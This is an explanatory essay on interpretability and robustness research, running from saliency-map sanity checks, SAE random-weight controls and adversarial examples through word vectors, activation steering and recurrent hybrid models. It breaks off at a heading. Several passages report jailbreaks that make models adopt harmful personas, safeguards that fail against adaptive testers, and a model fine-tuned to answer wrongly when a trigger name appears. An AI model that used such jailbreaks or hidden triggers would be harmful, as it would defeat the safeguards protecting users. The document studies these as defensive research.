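Finding the right description still takes a lot of expert time. Gurnee and colleagues could look for a curve because they knew that character counts run from 1 to 150, and they say this approach becomes difficult for concepts without an obvious order. They used only the list of features to describe the model's choice of the next word, and they didn't work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. Automatic labels for features don't yet solve this problem. T-Tech found that the published descriptions of its position features often sounded plausible but missed that the features tracked position.

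## How explanations and defences of image models were tested

In 2017 the lecture on visualizing networks in Stanford's CS231n also covered saliency maps and adversarial examples. A saliency map is supposed to show which pixels a network's answer depends on. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Adversarial examples were also the subject of a full guest lecture by Ian Goodfellow two weeks later. In 2025 Stanford listed them as a single item in a shared lecture. Few alignment researchers work on either topic now, but the tests that exposed weak saliency methods and defences are still useful, and researchers have used them to find similar problems in tools for language models.

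### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score S with respect to the pixels x:

map = ∂S/∂x

Backpropagation computes this gradient in one backward pass that continues to the pixels. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights. In the four-pixel example, the cat weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so those four numbers are the cat map for every picture. The fourth pixel matters most, because raising it by 1 raises the cat score by 2.

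Other methods produce pictures that are easier to look at. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. With pixels of 56, 231, 24 and 2, the map becomes 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, and these values add up to the cat score before the offset is added. The second pixel now dominates, largely because it is bright. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies by the difference between the two images. For a linear classifier and a black starting image, it gives the same four numbers. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

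People often judged these methods by whether the map looked sensible, for example whether it outlined the bird in a photo. There was no obvious alternative, because nobody knows what the correct map is for a deep network.

### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's weights with random numbers and computing the map again. A random network can't recognize birds, so if the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the trained network learned. They randomized Inception v3, an image network, in 17 stages from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

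| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values, or by differences from a blank image | The map looks similar, but its signs change |
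| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative gradients at each ReLU | The map stays almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | The map stays almost the same |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge by eye. The bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. In the four-pixel example, random weights of −0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and −0.6 give products of −16.8, 92.4, 24 and −1.2. The second product is still the largest in size because that pixel is bright, but its sign has flipped.

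In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, much as one would hope it would for a working network.

The maps that changed least also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained network. A tiny network that applies one 3×3 filter everywhere, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up helps to explain why. Nine positions of the filter cover a given pixel, each multiplying it by a different weight, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights at the positions where the ReLU is on. In a patch of plain sky, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have equal gradients. At an edge, some are on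 and others off, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out, even if the filter is random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the original test's result depends on the images. If a photo contains only a bird, any map that follows the image's contents will highlight the bird. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps then highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed this test. This seems a good reason not to rank methods by the original test alone. But passing doesn't make guided backpropagation safe on ordinary photos, where a user can't tell whether the map reflects the network or the image.

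Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a map can be misleading even if it depends on the weights. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies the test to a new image classifier and reports that the maps change substantially when the weights are random.

### Random networks and language-model tools

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It demonstrates this with a probe on a BERT model with random weights, which predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Even with random weights, the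 model gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector every time, so its activations contain information about which words are in the sentence.

The paper recommends comparing a result with what the same method finds in a randomized network, not just with chance. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes use the same idea, but they randomize the labels rather than the model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly on this comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated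 the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

One possible reason is that text is sparse, because any passage uses few of the words in the language. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions. An SAE can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing.

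In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and that a random network has plenty of them. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs, which included a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features in that model but couldn't make sense of most of the other features.

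Heap and colleagues' own results provide evidence for this explanation. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models mostly remained tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. The two sides agree on most of the facts. But Anthropic's control was less reassuring for large models than it might seem, because the gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest.

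*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. In the version closest to an ordinary SAE, each direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts.

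These directions are less random than they sound. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the SAE has 73,728 directions, so by chance the one closest to any given feature should have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. A direction that may drift to a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can then reach

0.8·0.1 + 0.6·√(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.68

with the feature, which is a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) likewise found, on an image model, that SAEs with random directions reconstructed activations worse in every setting while using more features. So training the directions clearly helps. But even with completely frozen directions, one of the SAEs matched the fully trained version at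 identifying concepts, with 0.70 for both.

The benchmarks are part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for automatic descriptions, and 0.035 for identifying concepts with one feature, for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the trained SAEs' lead of 0.03 is probably real on descriptions but could be noise on concepts. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE and leave out variation between training runs. Chanin also found that scores on two other measures in the standard benchmark could fall as an SAE trained for longer.

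Korznikov and colleagues say their results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and at least one measure now separates trained models from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had one in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions could still score well. The stable features also accounted for most of the reconstruction of activations. An alignment researcher who finds an SAE feature for deception could therefore train a second SAE and check whether the feature reappears.

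### How tiny pixel changes add up

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small to see could make an image network misclassify a photo. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this happened because deep networks were too linear, although many people suspected that they were too irregular.

Suppose that a linear classifier gives a photo x the score w·x + b and that nobody may change any pixel value by more than ε. The most damaging change raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε:

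η = ε·sign(w)

If there are n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 photo has n = 3,072 values. Suppose that they lie between 0 and 1, that m = 0.1, and that the classifier gives a photo of a dog a cat score of −1, which is a probability of 27%. Let ε be 0.008, or about two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Each change adds only 0.008 · 0.1 = 0.0008 to the score, but together they add

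3,072 · 0.0008 ≈ 2.46.

The score rises to 1.46 and the probability of "cat" to 81%. If the changes had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel, so the score would typically move by about 0.0008 · √3,072 ≈ 0.04 and the probability would stay within about one percentage point of 27%. This is why a network can classify noisy photos well and still fail on adversarial ones.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is close to a saliency map:

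η = ε·sign(∇L(x))

They called this the fast gradient sign method. Changing each pixel by about the smallest step an image file can store was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, the network that Olah's team later studied as InceptionV1. They also tested handwritten digits with a much larger ε of 0.25, at which people can see the changes but still read the digits easily. A softmax classifier got 99.9% of these altered images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

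The linearity argument is exact for linear classifiers, and *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls it the generally accepted explanation. It is less convincing for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction from a photo to its altered copy than in random directions. The gradient evidently still points towards mistakes, but linearity can't be the whole reason, and superposition may also contribute.

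### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

The obvious remedy is to train on altered images. In general form, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the change to the image, the limit ε applies to each pixel value, and y is the correct label. The inner problem finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to do well even then.

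The inner problem is easy for a linear classifier with two classes, because the worst change always lowers the correct class's lead by ε·Σ|w|, which is 2.46 in the example above. If the correct class leads by 3 on a photo, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−3)), about 0.05. The worst change cuts that lead to 0.54, which raises the loss to log(1 + exp(−0.54)), about 0.46. Training can lower this worst-case loss by moving weight away from pixels that add little useful information, since every nonzero weight increases the amount by which the lead can fall.

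Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method and trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered digits. The deeper network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its filters became more localized and easier to interpret. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error between 86% and 90%.

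But they measured the 17.9% with the same kind of attack that they had trained against. Any particular attack finds a change that is at most as bad as the worst one, so

error under the tested attack ≤ error under the worst allowed change.

A low attack success rate can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. In 2017 Madry and colleagues found that networks trained on images altered in one step could classify such images very well and still get almost every CIFAR-10 photo wrong when the attacker altered it in many small steps. They trained networks against the many-step attack instead.

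### Testers who adapt to the defence

Many other defences tried to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had just accepted, each meant to hold even if the attacker knew the network's weights. Seven of the nine relied at least partly on making gradients useless to the attacker. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set on how much an attacker could change an image.

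A defence can make the gradient useless to an attack, for example by rounding each pixel value before the network classifies the image. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow and finds few mistakes, although many images that fool the network may still exist. An adaptive tester keeps the rounding in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, which gives a usable approximate gradient. If a defence adds randomness instead, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

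The two defences that didn't rely on spoiled gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version still classified about 47% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly when the tester could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. That accuracy is low, but the defence kept most of the robustness its developers had reported.

Some language-model safeguards have shown the same gap. They stopped nearly every attempt in a fixed test set but often failed when testers designed new attempts with the safeguard in mind.

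### Why text is harder to measure than pixels

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that security problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate than the problem of defending image models. The image problem was already simplified, and a decade of work had made only slow progress on it.

Tests on images allow only changes that move no pixel value by more than a limit, ε. If ε is 0.008, everyone agrees that an altered photo of a dog still shows a dog and that the label "cat" is a mistake. Text has no comparable limit, because replacing one word can change the meaning, as in "river bank" to "savings bank", and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who wants harmful help also has no reason to stay close to any original text. Graders can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so two of them may report different failure rates for the same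 safeguard.

Searching for the worst input is also harder with text because, as with feature visualization, a tester can't change a token slightly. Automatic searches are therefore weaker, and people sometimes succeed where the software has failed. If a company changes its model or safeguards between tests, outsiders may be unable to repeat the result.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no allowed change to a photo's pixels will fool a model, instead of searching for one that does. The linear classifier above will classify a photo correctly under every allowed change if the correct class leads by more than 2.46. A similar guarantee for a language model would first need an agreed set of texts to cover, and no such set exists for most kinds of misuse.

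## Word vectors and recurrent networks

Stanford's 2017 language course introduced word vectors in its second lecture and recurrent networks in its eighth. Language models now learn token vectors during pretraining, so hardly anyone makes word vectors the way that course taught. But students also learned to do arithmetic with the vectors, and researchers now do much the same arithmetic on a model's activations to change its behaviour. Several recent language models contain a newer form of recurrent network, even though recurrent networks seemed obsolete once transformers took over.

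### How word2vec learns

Word2vec, which Google researchers introduced in 2013, turns each word into a vector of a few hundred numbers. Its best-known version, skip-gram, goes through a large text and tries to predict each word's neighbours from the word's own vector. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, maximize the average over all positions t of

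Σ log p(w(t+j) | w(t)),

where j runs over the neighbouring positions, up to c words away on either side. A softmax gives the probability that word o appears near word i:

p(o | i) = exp(u(o)·v(i)) / Σ exp(u(w)·v(i))

"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" gives every word two vectors, v for when it is the centre word and u for when it is a neighbour. To calculate the probability of a neighbour given a centre word, the model divides the exponential of u·v for that pair by the sum of the same exponential over every possible neighbour in the vocabulary. The vocabulary had 692,000 words in the paper's main experiments, so computing this sum for every pair of words would take far too long.

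Mikolov and colleagues therefore used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour they draw a few random words r, and the model only has to tell the real neighbour from the random ones:

loss = −log σ(u(o)·v(i)) − Σ log σ(−u(r)·v(i))

Suppose that the centre word is "river", the real neighbour is "bank" and the random word is "piano", and that the dot product of "river" is 2 with "bank" and −1 with "piano". The loss is −log σ(2) − log σ(1), or 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. The next training step moves the vector for "river" towards that of "bank" and away from that of "piano". The method is the same logistic regression as in a linear probe, except that training adjusts the inputs as well as the weights. After many steps, words with similar neighbours, such as "river" and "stream", have similar vectors.

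### King − man + woman

Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, differences between the vectors also had meanings. Here is an invented example with two numbers per word:

man = (1, 1), woman = (1, −1), king = (4, 1), queen = (4, −1)

Going from "man" to "woman" lowers the second number by 2, and so does going from "king" to "queen". Therefore

king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (4, −1),

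which is "queen".

Mikolov and colleagues explain why arithmetic like this can work. The dot products correspond to logarithms of probabilities, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities that the two words give to each neighbour. For example, "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River". *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the royal example with explicit error terms. It shows that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen" to the extent that "man" and "queen" together predict the same neighbouring words as "king" and "woman" together.

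With real vectors, the sum almost never equals a word's vector exactly, so the standard test takes the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the sum. Mikolov and colleagues got up to 61% of the standard analogies right with 300-dimensional vectors. They mention in parentheses that they exclude the input words from the search.

Excluding the input words matters a lot. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them as answers, the nearest word was the starting word ("king", in this example) 93% of the time and the equivalent of "woman" another 5%. The test can give the right answer even when the arithmetic falls well short of it. If we change "woman" to (1, 0.5) in the invented vectors, the sum is (4, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "king" and 0.93 with "queen". The sum is only a quarter of the way from "king"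 to "queen", but "queen" wins because "king" is excluded. "Queen" can win even if we move in the opposite direction by computing king − woman + man, as long as no other word is closer.

Linzen ran both kinds of shortcut as baselines. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the third word gave the correct answer 70% of the time, and moving in the wrong direction gave it 45% of the time. Over all categories, the ordinary method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%. So the differences between vectors carry information, but the usual score exaggerates how consistent they are. The size of the exaggeration also depends on the test set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

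### Several meanings in one vector

Word2vec gives "bank" a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or money. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that the separate meanings are still in there. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that a word's vector is close to an average of the vectors its meanings would have had, weighted by how often each occurs. If 80% of the uses of "bank" are about money, then

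v(bank) ≈ 0.8·v(money bank) + 0.2·v(river bank).

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into invented words, each with two known meanings, and learned vectors for them. With ten such pairs, the predicted and learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

Recovering the meanings from the vectors alone is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues got around this by making all the words share the same parts. They looked for about 2,000 directions A, which they called atoms of discourse, such that

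v(word) ≈ Σ αⱼ·Aⱼ, with at most five nonzero α

for every word. The five atoms for "tie" were close to words about clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers are a mistake, and the method often got the last atom or two wrong. In a test with 200 ambiguous words, it had to pick out a word's true meanings from a list of 20. About 65% of its picks were right and it found 75% of the true meanings, roughly as well as graduate students who weren't native speakers of English.

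This older method is very nearly a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its atoms correspond to an SAE's directions and its coefficients to the SAE's feature strengths, and Arora and colleagues described word meanings as lying in "linear superposition". But the method worked on one fixed vector per word and had no trained encoder, so it had to find the coefficients by solving an optimization problem.

Some of the difficulties were also the same. Around 100 atoms seemed meaningless, and many of these appeared in a large number of words. To settle on 2,000 atoms, Arora and colleagues reran the method from different random starting points and checked that most of the same atoms reappeared, much as Gerasimov and colleagues did with SAEs ten years later. Stanford still listed the paper as additional reading in 2026, and it is probably more useful to an alignment student today than it was to a language student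 when it came out.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalizes all this to neural networks. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues made popular in 2022, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Most of the work they surveyed assumes the hypothesis to justify probes, SAEs or steering.

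The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features this way, is false. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, for example, and Haiku represents character counts along a curve. The weak form, that networks represent some features this way, is clearly true, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to refute, and that evidence for one feature in one model is only weak evidence about other features or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses.

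Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how researchers define it. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at predicting whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Someone who had tried only the black and white labels would have concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

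### Steering a model with a difference of activations

If a feature is a direction, adding that direction to the activations should strengthen the feature. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, cite word2vec arithmetic as a precedent for doing this. Their method works like Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts but needs only one contrasting pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". They apply it to the residual stream h at one layer:

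h ← h + c·(h(Love) − h(Hate)),

where c sets the strength. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with "you are so beautiful".

Topics were easy to control this way. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, adding a vector for weddings raised the share of outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Toxicity was harder to control. On Meta's older OPT model, steering cut the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text noticeably less fluent, and on LLaMA-3 it only cut the score from 0.114 to 0.108.

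In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that tried to keep Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in their normal role as a helpful assistant. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions with five different prompts per character. For each character, they averaged the activations over only the answers in which the model played the part. They then subtracted the average over the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get a direction v, the Assistant Axis.

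Moving activations along the axis changed how readily the models dropped their usual identity. When steered away from the assistant end, Qwen answered as an economist born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, the models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. Harmful requests were more likely to succeed after such drift, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance from the assistant isn't the same as harm, because "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful answers.

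To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the component along the axis:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and the minimum τ is 5, an activation with a component of 3 along v gets 2·v added, and one with a component of 7 stays the same. Enforcing this minimum is gentler than ordinary steering, which shifts every activation. The minimum was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

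The test used jailbreaks that assign the model a character who would comply with a harmful request. Across the three models, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 88% of the time without intervention. With the minimum in place, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

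That is a large effect for a change that needs no training, but it would still leave more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures probably overstate the effect a little. None of the four tests measures whether the model can still play a harmless character when a user wants one, the ability I expect the method to damage.

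Other studies found steering less dependable. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing styles on two small open models. Bullet points and a formal tone were easy to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors worked on the kind of question used to make them but did much worse on emails or summaries. Combining up to four vectors weakened the styles, whichever method the researchers used. Steering can also affect safety: *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering for unrelated traits made jailbreaks more successful, and that a learned correction reduces the problem. Anyone who steers a model should therefore measure refusals as well as the intended trait.

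### Vanishing gradients

A recurrent network updates its hidden state at every word, so a word's influence on a later state has to pass through every step in between. With a single number as the state and no nonlinear function, the update is

h(t) = w·h(t−1) + u·x(t),

and the influence of h(0) on h(t) is w multiplied by itself t times. If w is 0.9, the influence is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, after a hundred. The gradient shrinks by the same factor on its way back, so training teaches the network a lot about nearby words and almost nothing about distant ones. The usual nonlinear function, tanh, makes this worse because its slope is never more than 1.

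If w is 1.1, the factor after a hundred steps is about 13,800, and a single update can ruin the weights. The standard remedy is to scale the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a limit. Language-model developers still do this, although most of them no longer train recurrent networks.

The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, deals with vanishing gradients by keeping a separate memory c and adding to it:

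c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g, h(t) = o·tanh(c(t))

Here g is the new content, and f, i and o are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The gate f controls how much of the memory to keep, i how much new content to add, and o how much of the memory to output. Along the direct path from one memory to the next, the gradient is multiplied only by f. If f stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after a hundred steps, and at 0.999, 90% remains.

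Residual connections do the same thing across layers instead of words. A layer computes x + F(x), whose derivative is 1 + F′(x), so part of the gradient passes through unchanged even when F′ is tiny. Highway networks, from 2015, used LSTM-style gates between layers, and the image network ResNet dropped the gates later that year. The transformer's residual stream therefore resembles an LSTM memory that keeps its contents by default. To remove something from it, a layer has to add the negative of that thing. A student who understands why the LSTM adds to its memory already has a good idea of why transformers have a residual stream.

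### What is now only history

Much of the rest of the unit no longer helps with current models. Courses compared the LSTM with variants such as the GRU, which merges the memory with the hidden state and uses two gates instead of three. Few people working on language models need to choose between them now, although newer recurrent layers still have gates of some kind.

In translation with recurrent networks, an encoder turned the sentence into a hidden state, and a decoder generated the translation from it. The hidden state had a fixed size, so a sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same number of values as a sentence of five. In 2014 Bahdanau and colleagues solved this problem by letting the decoder use the encoder's state for every word, which they called attention. The transformer uses attention without recurrence, so the older translation systems are useful mainly for explaining why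 attention was introduced.

Tree-shaped networks have left even less behind. They needed a parse of every sentence, whereas a transformer learns what it needs from plain text.

### Reading the state of a recurrent network

People were looking for units they could interpret in language models before the transformer. In 2015 Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time, using *War and Peace* and the source code of Linux. One memory cell kept track of the position within a line, and another was active inside quotation marks. Many other cells had no role that people could identify. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) notes that Karpathy, Johnson and Li also sorted the model's errors into classes, such as mistakes on rare words.

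Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a similar network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and that unit alone was enough to classify film reviews with about 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit's value, the network generated positive or negative reviews depending on the value they chose. Their work on this "sentiment neuron" was an early example of both probing and steering a language model, although it used a single unit rather than a direction across many units.

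Recurrent networks also provided one of the clearest counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They then tried to replace one stored symbol by editing the hidden state. If each position has its own set of directions, swapping the values along those directions should work.

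| Size of hidden state | Sequences repeated correctly | Success of edits along separate directions | Success of edits by scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks stored the symbols at different scales, much as the number 7.35 stores three digits in one quantity. The 3 has no direction of its own and can be changed only by adding or subtracting tenths. Csordás and colleagues discovered this after noticing that the gates closed gradually, so that each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale. The large networks had enough room for separate directions, which makes the result less worrying for large language models. But a researcher who had searched only for directions would have found nothing in the small networks, which did the task almost perfectly.

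### Recurrence in current models

It would be wrong to tell a student that recurrence is obsolete. Attention has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent state stays the same size. Newer designs such as Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV also avoid the slow step-by-step training of older recurrent networks by making the update linear in the state:

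h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t)

Two recurrent steps of the form a·h + b combine into one step of the same form, because a₂·(a₁·h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)·h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). A computer can therefore combine many pairs of steps at once, then pairs of the results, instead of computing each state in turn. This doesn't work for an LSTM, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state.

Several recent open models combine recurrent layers with attention. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs recurrence and attention side by side within each layer. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

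Researchers have begun to work out what attention and recurrence each do in hybrid language models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read text, then erased either the attention memory or the recurrent state. With only the attention memory, the models could still look up a value or an item in a list, at 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy. With only the recurrent state, they never could. But they followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70% to 80% as well as usual with only the recurrent state, and about 1% of the time with only the attention memory. In the latter case, they could correctly name the language they were supposed to use but still answered in English.

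Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, which might explain some of this. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from the first text in the language requested in the second. The recurrent state seems to hold a rough impression of the text rather than a list of its words. After reading "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only that state tended to answer that "sleep" had been on the list.

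The division of labour between recurrent and attention layers isn't always so clear. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that need two facts, such as where a ball is if it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. They copied the final token's activations from one story into another and checked whether the model then looked up Alice's location in the new story. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and an attention layer used it to find the place. But recurrent layers can evidently do some of the lookup themselves, because in four of the seven hybrids they tested, changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer also shifted the answer, multiplying the odds of the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that in Qwen3.5, attention contributed more to answering questions about a text and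 the recurrent layers contributed more to predicting ordinary text.

### Which interpretability methods carry over

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV, and most of what they tried worked. Steering affected these models somewhat less than comparable transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on a transformer of similar size, and had little effect on sycophancy in either. They could also steer by adding a vector to the recurrent state, which made RWKV tell a story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering one of them.

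Another method, the tuned lens, trains a small linear map at each layer to extract a next-token prediction. In the recurrent models, as in transformers, these predictions improved from layer to layer. In the last test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on "Alice" prompts, which the model answered correctly, could still pick out the right answer on "Bob" prompts, with AUROCs above 0.7 even on harder questions.

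All three methods work on the residual stream, which these models share with transformers, so it isn't surprising that the methods work on both. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes for lies worked on the largest Qwen3.5 model. Methods that trace which token attends to which, as in the work on induction heads, can't show what passes through a recurrent state. In a hybrid model, they could miss the part that makes the model follow an instruction.

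### Planning in a game-playing network

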